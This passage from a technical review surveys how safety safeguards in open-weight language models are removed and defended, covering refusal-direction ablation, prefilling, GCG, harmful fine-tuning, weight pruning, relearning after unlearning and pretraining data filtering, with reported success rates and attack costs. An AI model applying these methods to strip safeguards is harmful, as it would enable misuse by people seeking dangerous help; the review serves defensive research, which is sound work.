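INSEP with its default settings outperformed every tuned rival, so its first place on this model looks fairly secure. But tuning closed much of the gap for representation rerouting and AMRA, which suggests that the main comparison overstates INSEP's lead. The tuned results come from one training run per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

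INSEP also ranked first when the prefilling results were left out. Those results could have favored it unfairly, because its training includes a term against that attack and most of the other defenses have nothing similar. Without them, INSEP's mean composite was 0.789 and the next best was 0.540.

The attackers estimated their directions from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training requests, which may have favored the defense. When an attacker used a separate set of requests on Llama-3.2-1B, harm was 0.03 with INSEP and 0.49 without a defense. This is reassuring, but it covers one small model and one kind of attack.

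### Attacks that remain untested

The comparison does not include DDO or Bait-and-Recover because both appeared too late. No common test shows whether INSEP's approach works better than a decoy.

The attackers in the comparison took new measurements of each defended model, and one searched automatically for the best edit. But Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimization to find new refusal directions in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues had done with ordinary models. They describe INSEP as making attacks that depend on an estimate harder, and they don't claim that it stops every attacker. This gap should be taken seriously because DDO had also looked nearly perfect against plain ablation, but failed once the attacker adapted to it.

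Harmful fine-tuning is a clearer limitation. Brugere and colleagues left it out of their main comparison after a small test on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of harmful training, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727 and the INSEP model had 0.717. Models with the other six defenses scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker does no fine-tuning, and Gao and colleagues do not claim to protect against it.

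ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning either. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time, about as often as without a defense. When Kuo and colleagues added ART to TAR, the success rate of fine-tuning fell to 43%, but abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time.

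## Spreading safety through the network

Defenses built around the refusal direction still leave attackers a specific target to find. A more ambitious approach is to make refusal depend on so much of the network that removing any small part would help an attacker little. Researchers call such safeguards "distributed" or "deep", but they use these words for at least four different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

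### Four kinds of distribution

Safety can extend over:

- token positions, if the model can still refuse after writing the beginning of a harmful answer
- layers, if blocks at many depths contribute to refusal
- components, if many attention heads, neurons or individual weights contribute
- dimensions of activation space, if several directions can cause refusal and removing one leaves the others working

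A thought experiment shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the invented three-number model has 60 attention heads scattered over all its layers. Each head can detect a harmful request without help from the others, and each then writes $0.1\hat r$ to the residual stream. Together they write $6\hat r$, and the model refuses whenever the component along $\hat r$ is above 4. An attacker who disables heads one at a time has to disable 20 of them before the model answers. Judged by its components or its layers, this safeguard is well distributed. Directional ablation removes it in one step:

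$$6\hat r - (\hat r\cdot 6\hat r)\,\hat r = 6\hat r - 6\hat r = 0$$

Neither adding more heads nor writing the signal at every token of the answer helps, because at every token ablation removes whatever the heads write along $\hat r$.

Conversely, a single head might write along three perpendicular directions, any one of which is enough to make the model refuse. Ablating one direction would then not stop the refusals, but disabling the head would remove all three directions.

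Gemma-2-9B may be an example of a safeguard with many parts and one weak point. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that the attention heads most involved in safety are concentrated toward the early layers in Llama-3 and Mistral models but spread across many depths in Gemma-2-9B, the only one of the three that withstood the paper's attack. Plain abliteration, however, worked on Gemma-2-9B in Truong's tests.

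### How concentrated ordinary safety training is

Much of the interest in distribution goes back to two papers from 2024, one about weights and the other about token positions.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave every weight in two Llama-2 chat models a pair of importance scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for following ordinary instructions. In the version that worked best, the score estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on sample responses $x$ would change if the weight were zero:

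$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\,W_{ij}\,\nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|$$

They then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary use. After they set these weights to zero, less than 3% of the total, the 7B model refused almost no harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. They got a similar result by treating each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 pieces, or about 2.5%.

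Later studies put the share even lower. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) changed 0.19% of the weights in the same 7B model, roughly 13 million weights. The model then answered about half of harmful requests, with almost no loss on a short ability test, but they had not yet compared this with changing a random 0.19%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites other recent work that found safety relies on less than 1% of parameters. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that one neuron can be enough to bypass safety in seven models with up to 70 billion parameters.

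Some evidence suggests, however, that safety does not have its own directions in a model's weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful fine-tuning than for useful fine-tuning, but they mattered for both. Confining an update to them improved mathematical ability more than confining it to random directions did when the training data was mathematics, and increased harmfulness more when the data was harmful. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of the two reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

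I don't think these results contradict each other.

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights most important for safety without sparing those that serve other purposes too, and average accuracy fell to about 35%. Much of what refusal depends on is therefore shared with other abilities, but an attacker needs to find only the small part that serves refusal alone.

### Past the first few tokens

The other 2024 paper is about where in an answer safety training acts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain the problem with a product of probabilities. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer and $h_1$ the answer's first token. Then

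$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the left side to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the second factor stays at 1. The model then looks safe until someone supplies $h_1$ by prefilling.

Qi and colleagues found that this shortcut is nearly enough to pass a safety test. The Llama-2-7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.

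As a remedy, they trained the chat model on what they call safety recovery examples. Half of the time, the training text contains a harmful request, then up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then an abrupt refusal. Training on 256 harmful requests in this form, along with ordinary instructions, reduced the success rate of a five-token prefilling attack from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of GCG, the attack that appends an adversarial string, fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

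*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in stages, which suppresses unsafe text further into the response. Averaged over three models, this suppression was 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100 as with standard preference training. The models also resisted prefilling better.

A model can refuse late in an answer without a signal at every token, though. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal assessment of harm is concentrated at the formatting tokens that open its turn and is much weaker in the text it generates. Reinserting those tokens partway through a harmful answer makes the assessment easy to read, but someone running a downloaded copy of the model has no reason to reinsert them.

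None of these attacks removes a direction, which is the test that extended refusal faced.

### Training more attention heads to refuse

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, worked on components. They scored each head by how much it writes along the refusal direction $r$:

$$s = \frac{|O \cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

where $O$ is the head's output. In the thought experiment, every head would score 0.1. Real models are much less even. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads was enough to get detailed answers to requests the model had refused.

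To spread refusal across more attention heads, Huang and colleagues switched off a random half of the heads at each step while training the model to refuse. If refusal relied on a few heads, they would often be off, so training favors refusals that many different sets of heads can produce. All the heads stayed on when the model was trained on ordinary instructions.

After this training, harmfulness rose much more slowly as the researchers disabled heads. The training also helped against jailbreak prompts. Four attacks had succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time on four models, and the rate fell to 4% or less in 14 of the 16 combinations of attack and model. The other two, both on Qwen2, fell to 8% and 21%. No ability score fell by more than 2.5 points, and over-refusal hardly changed. However, the main comparison is with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the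 extra refusal training rather than from training with heads missing.

For abliteration, the main uncertainty is which directions the additional heads write along. They may all write along $r$, as in the thought experiment, in which case ablating $r$ would remove all their contributions at once. Some may instead now cause refusal through other directions, which the score would not detect. In either case, the model would be harder to break by disabling high-scoring heads. Directional ablation would distinguish the two cases, but the main experiments did not include it.

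### Circuit breakers

Instead of spreading refusal, a developer can protect against what happens once refusal has failed. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that the internal states behind a harmful answer no longer lead to one. Their main method is representation rerouting. It compares the activations of the original model, $h_{\text{orig}}$, with those of the model in training, $h_{\text{new}}$, using one loss on harmful text and another on text the model should handle as before:

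$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

The rerouting loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. For example, if the original activation was $(5, 4, 2)$, then $(2, -2, -1)$ would give zero loss, because $10 - 8 - 2 = 0$. Later layers then receive an activation unrelated to the one they would have used to continue the answer, and the output tends to break down.

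A model that refuses doesn't normally enter these states, so the researchers produced them in training by deleting the harmful requests from many of the examples and keeping only the answers.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting | Mistral-7B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
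| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Steering against refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

Scores for conversation and general ability barely moved, although Llama-3 refused 6.2% of ordinary chat requests, up from 2.2%. The last row is the most relevant to activation-level tampering. Rerouting probably helps there because suppressing refusal doesn't restore the states needed to write the answer. However, protection was weaker for kinds of harm that weren't in the training data.

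The results against attacks on model internals did not hold up well. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate after a few simple changes to the embedding attack. *INSEP* reports that an attack that removes several directions breaks rerouting even where removing one does not.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, has the model practice under interference. In the targeted version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each step first searches for a small perturbation $\delta$ of the activations $h$ that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ more likely. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the refusal $y$ anyway:

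$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(h+\delta,\ \tilde y), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_\theta(h+\delta^{*},\ y)$$

The earlier, untargeted version only pushes the model away from the correct response. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, and in their main experiment they perturbed the input embeddings too. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded at these rates:

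| Attack | Original | Extra refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounts for much of the improvement in three of the four rows, but the perturbations clearly improve the results further. The general knowledge score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Although the training perturbs activations, every attack in this test used text.

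In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested the untargeted version against directional ablation. They expected the interference to spread refusal over more dimensions of Llama-2-7B's activations, but it concentrated refusal in fewer. The two leading directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the ordinary chat model. Refusal was also no more spread out across layers.

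The LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests after its own refusal direction was ablated, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary model. With 520 test requests, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that LAT helped. A version trained only with perturbed input embeddings refused 38.1%. These results cover one model and perturbations at a single layer, so they don't settle how the targeted version would do. The shape of the activations alone also can't establish how a model will behave, because *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that very different internal states can produce the same behavior.

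### The case for distribution

Distributing safety through the network is meant to make tampering harder, because an attacker would have to edit more places and those extra edits would do more damage to the model. The evidence for these premises is uneven.

Huang and colleagues measured how spreading safety affects the number of places an attacker must edit, at least for attention heads. But one operation can edit many places. Abliteration uses a single vector to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Fine-tuning can change all the weights without the attacker knowing which ones matter, and it may not even need to change those that carry refusal. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 ordinary instructions, the model answered 94% of harmful requests. Freezing the 48% of weights most important for safety left the figure at 94%, and freezing 67% lowered it only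 to 89%. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safeguard. Resistance to direction removal depends instead on the number of dimensions that carry refusal, and there is little evidence that training can usefully increase it, though Labunets's small experiment with varied refusals is encouraging.

Measurements also support the claim that wider edits do more damage. Accuracy fell to 35% when Wei and colleagues removed safety weights indiscriminately, and Qwen2.5-3B began to lose coherence when Wang and colleagues ablated three or more dimensions. But an attacker can choose edits more carefully, as Wei and colleagues did when they spared the shared weights. The claim needs testing on models trained to distribute refusal, against attackers who try to preserve the model's abilities. The closest case is ReFAT, where the persistent attack also damaged the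 model. For head dropout and recovery examples, the claim is still an assumption.

Researchers have also mostly assumed, rather than measured, that spreading safety through the network makes attacks take more time or money. Studies usually report how often an attack succeeds but seldom how much time or money it took. *TamperBench* found versions of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and with LAT vulnerable, even though the search behind each fine-tuning result was short. However much time or money an attack takes, only the first person to strip a model of its safeguards has to spend it.

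## Removing the dangerous knowledge instead of guarding it

All of these defenses are meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it already has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from having that knowledge. An attacker could still remove the model's refusals, but the resulting model would be "compliant" without being "competent", in Dombrowski and colleagues' terms, because it would know too little to help much with dangerous requests.

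Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge in two main ways. They can change a finished model, which is called unlearning, or they can filter the relevant documents out of the data before training, so that the model never reads them. Casper and colleagues link filtering to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

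A low test score doesn't reveal whether a model has lost a fact or merely stopped producing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a precise way to tell the two apart. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world in which it was founded in 1949, and suppose that a developer in each world trains a model and then makes it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody could work out from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

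$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U$ is the unlearning method, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that a model can't guess from other things it knows.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly. They take a set of unrelated facts, such as the dates of events, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on some, and test it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't help the model guess the date of an unrelated one. If the retrained model gets the other dates right, those dates must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

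### RMU and how easily it comes undone

Much of the evidence concerns Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, RMU uses a "forget" set of text containing the unwanted knowledge and a "retain" set of general text. Its loss has one term for each:

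$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_f$ is text to forget, $x_r$ is text to retain, $u$ is a random unit vector, $c$ scales it, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text toward the same random vector, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second keeps activations on the retained text close to their original values. Neither term measures whether the facts are still stored in the weights.

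Unlearning methods leave most of the targeted knowledge in the model's weights. Deeb and Roger applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 questions, and tested it on 157 others. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for dates of historical events, general knowledge and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy to 25% on questions about knowledge the model was meant to keep, retraining recovered much of the knowledge about dates.

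The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy on these. Experiments that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. The retraining test can also miss hidden knowledge, for instance if a model suppresses each fact in a separate part of the network.

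Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning directly with training a model to refuse. They protected the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, in three ways: with RMU, with an unlearning method called NPO, and with preference training that taught it to refuse hazardous questions. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The protected versions scored as follows:

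| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

RMU hid the answers from someone who only read the activations. But removing directions from the activations restored the full score without any training, and general knowledge barely changed. By that standard, RMU is a localized safeguard, much like refusal, even though it is meant to remove the knowledge. Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts unrelated to the hazardous material also brought the RMU model's score back to 61.6%. NPO was more resistant, but applying it had lowered the model's general knowledge score by 6 points.

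### Steps to relearn

An attacker with suitable data can also retrain a model directly on the missing subject. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many training steps this takes. They fine-tuned protected models on hazardous biology until the models scored above 60% on WMDP, stopping after about 510 steps if a model had not reached that score. They repeated the attack at five learning rates, which set the size of each step. The table shows three of these rates and most of the methods they tested. A dash means the study gives no result.

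| Model | Starting score | Steps at lowest rate | Steps at 10 times that rate | Steps at 30 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached | 30 | 23 |
| Representation rerouting | 25% | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached | 66 | 66 |
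| Deep Ignorance (filtered data) | 41% | – | not reached | 126 |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine defenses applied to Llama lasted the full 510 steps. A tester who tried only that rate could have reported a success for most of them. At the two higher rates in the table, none lasted beyond 70 steps. (The undefended Llama scored only 48% here, compared with 73% in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, so the scores aren't comparable across studies.)

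The filtered model in the last row took almost twice as many steps as TAR at the highest rate, but it is a different model from Llama, with a different training history. Its failure to relearn at the middle rate is weak evidence about filtering, because that rate is about the lowest at which even its unfiltered counterpart learns effectively. A fair test has to compare two models that differ only in their training data.

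### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist. Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which covers about 92% of the pretraining data.
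2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one really contains the unwanted material. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

The filtering takes less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the 500-billion-token main training set and 9.4% of those in a final 50-billion-token stage. A weaker version used the classifier in that final stage and removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents.

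Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score above chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. They did better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, where models protected with circuit breakers scored lower than the filtered models.

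Outside biology, the filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. None of these models is very capable, though. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached 50% on the hazardous biology questions. They also caution that removing so much data could have effects that standard tests miss.

#### Resistance to tampering

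The main attack fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted it far better than models with circuit breakers, whether alone or combined with latent adversarial training. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defenses. They left out TAR, which earlier tests had found fragile and damaging.

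Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is a more revealing test, because it teaches the model nothing about biological threats. It quickly undid the circuit breakers but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if circuit breakers suppress knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

The researchers also searched for perturbations of the models' activations, the attack closest to activation-level tampering. The perturbations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the harder test, so they may have improved guessing instead of recovering knowledge. The researchers did not include abliteration in the comparison. The models had no chat training, so they probably had little refusal to remove.

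#### The price of 10,000 steps

Casper said in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost.

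*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these fine-tuning runs takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs roughly $50. It concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data.

The need for suitable data could be the main obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make and are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes the questions as covering precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge, with the most sensitive material deliberately left out. Assembling a dataset of the dangerous information itself could require expertise that an attacker hopes to get from the model.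 Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be, so it's hard to say how much protection this obstacle gives.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in a case where the data to remove is easy to define. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $47 to $79, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but from a very low starting point.

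### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model doesn't need to have memorized a fact if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Someone who connects a downloaded model to a search engine could get the same benefit.

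Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model helps because they disrupt the model's processing of hazardous text, wherever the text came from. Models with both defenses did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also resisted activation perturbations and prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstracts in the prompt.

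How much this matters depends on the task. If the answer is in one abstract, the attacker could read the abstract themselves, and the model adds little. The model adds more when the task involves combining many documents or troubleshooting an experiment, but these questions don't measure its ability to do either.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology papers to contain errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

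### A challenge to the evidence for filtering

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether knowledge a model lacks is necessarily slow to relearn. They argued on theoretical grounds that relearning speed depends on how a model's weights respond to training, and that two models containing the same information can respond very differently.

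A model with only two weights is enough to see this. Suppose its output is $abx$, where the input $x$ is either 1 or −1, and an attacker wants the output to equal $x$. The squared-error loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L} = \big((ab-1)\,b,\ (ab-1)\,a\big)$$

If the developer releases the model with $(a, b) = (0, 1)$, its output is always zero and contains no information about the right answer. But the gradient there is $(-1, 0)$, so one training step of size 1 moves the weights to $(1, 1)$, where every answer is correct. A model released at $(0, 0)$ also always outputs zero, but its gradient is zero too, so gradient descent never changes it.

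A guarantee that a model will need at least some number of training steps to learn information it lacks must hold in the fastest case, which takes one step, so it can't promise more than one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that removing information isn't enough to support a claim of resistance, which also needs assumptions about the attacker's training process. They say that filtering and unlearning may still be useful.

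#### The rescaling experiment

Their experiment applies the same idea to the Deep Ignorance models. A function-preserving rescaling changes a model's parameters without changing its outputs, but alters how the model responds to further training. It requires no data and very little computation. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 hazardous-biology questions, with and without rescaling, and held back 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs after 293 training steps, except in the last column, which gives medians.

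| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Steps to first reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's apparent resistance. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues call the original tamper-resistance results artifacts of how the developers happened to represent the model, and suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance.

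The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The held-back questions are the better measure of relearned knowledge, because a model can memorize answers to questions it has trained on. On the held-back questions, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, leaving the filtered model 6 points behind. With three runs and only 100 test questions, that remaining gap is uncertain and could be larger or smaller.

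The comparison is also uneven because the researchers used rescaling to speed up learning only in the filtered model. The unfiltered model might have learned faster with rescaling too. To measure what filtering contributes, a tester would need to give each model the rescaling that most helps the attacker.

The attack used only plain gradient descent at one learning rate. Much practical fine-tuning uses optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight, and rescaling could affect those differently. The attack trained on exam-style questions for 293 steps, while the original attack used scientific papers for about 10,000 steps. The three runs differed only in the order of the training questions, and both models came from the same project, so the results can't establish how often rescaling would matter elsewhere.

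Still, a single counterexample refutes a guarantee. The experiment shows that missing knowledge alone doesn't determine how many steps a filtered model resists. It also gives some reason to doubt the size of Deep Ignorance's advantage, though it doesn't show that the advantage is zero. Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect in a single run on a tiny language model after unlearning, where rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

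### Making the knowledge harder to learn

If relearning depends on how the weights respond to training, a developer can try to control that response. In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Their method relies on the activation functions inside a model's MLP blocks. The simplest of these, ReLU, outputs positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. When the input is negative, its slope is zero, so no training signal passes back through it.

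In gradient sealing, the developer trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and records which units change most. The developer then trains the original model so that forbidden text gives those units strongly negative inputs. This should make later fine-tuning on similar text less effective. Li and colleagues report that the method resists such fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning does on WMDP and on a set of facts about fictional authors.

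One of their preliminary experiments supports the choice of units. They took a model that had never seen the facts to be blocked and weakened the training signal through the units that the disposable copy had identified. Blocking the signal completely in 10% of the units in each layer reduced what the model learned by a modest 24%. The seal is also limited because it is part of the released weights, which an attacker can change.

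Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, act earlier, during pretraining. They filtered medical text out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting those documents. The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

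| Protection | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. However, the attack's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens, so the attack still needed little training. The benefit was also less durable on medical exam questions, where the suppressed model ended up level with the one trained without individual medical words. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule they found for each model, which makes the comparison more informative than one at a single fixed rate.

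### Which dangers suit filtering

Filtering works best when a danger depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Parts of biology fit this description, and developers of specialized biological models already filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. Several developers of leading language models also say they filter harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

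Even in biology, filtering out one subject can weaken a model's knowledge of related ones. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, their models also got worse at biology questions, though less than at medical ones. A developer who removes more text to catch indirect sources of a dangerous fact will also remove more of what students and researchers need.

Filtering seems much less suited to preventing tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful content out of the training data, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model can be rude or compliant without any specialized knowledge. A few examples are enough to bring out such behavior, whereas a model has to learn an obscure laboratory fact from some source.

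Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case. WMDP's cybersecurity questions test whether a model can reason about source code, interpret the structure of files and network traffic, and use common security tools. Programmers need the same skills to find and fix bugs. A filter strict enough to remove those skills would make the model worse at ordinary programming, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

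There is also less evidence about removing cyber skills. Łucki and colleagues focused on biology partly because unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity score much less, which made the cybersecurity results more volatile. Deeb and Roger's test for hidden knowledge also doesn't work well for cyber skills, because it needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, and practice on one programming problem usually helps with the next.

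Attackers in cybersecurity can also often supply the missing facts themselves. GLM-5.3 had access to the public Firefox fixes that it turned into working attacks, and the difficult part was working out how to exploit the flaws they revealed. Removing old vulnerability reports from its training data might have made it less familiar with common techniques, but it could still have read the code.

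## Whether any safeguard in the weights can hold in principle

Every defense described so far has either failed against some attack or not yet been tested against the attacks most likely to break it. This may be because the methods are new. A more worrying possibility is that no safeguard in the weights can stop someone who has a copy of them.

### The general argument

The argument that no safeguard in the weights can hold in principle has four premises: the attacker has every parameter, can try as often as they like in private, never has to deal with a later fix, and needs to succeed only once.

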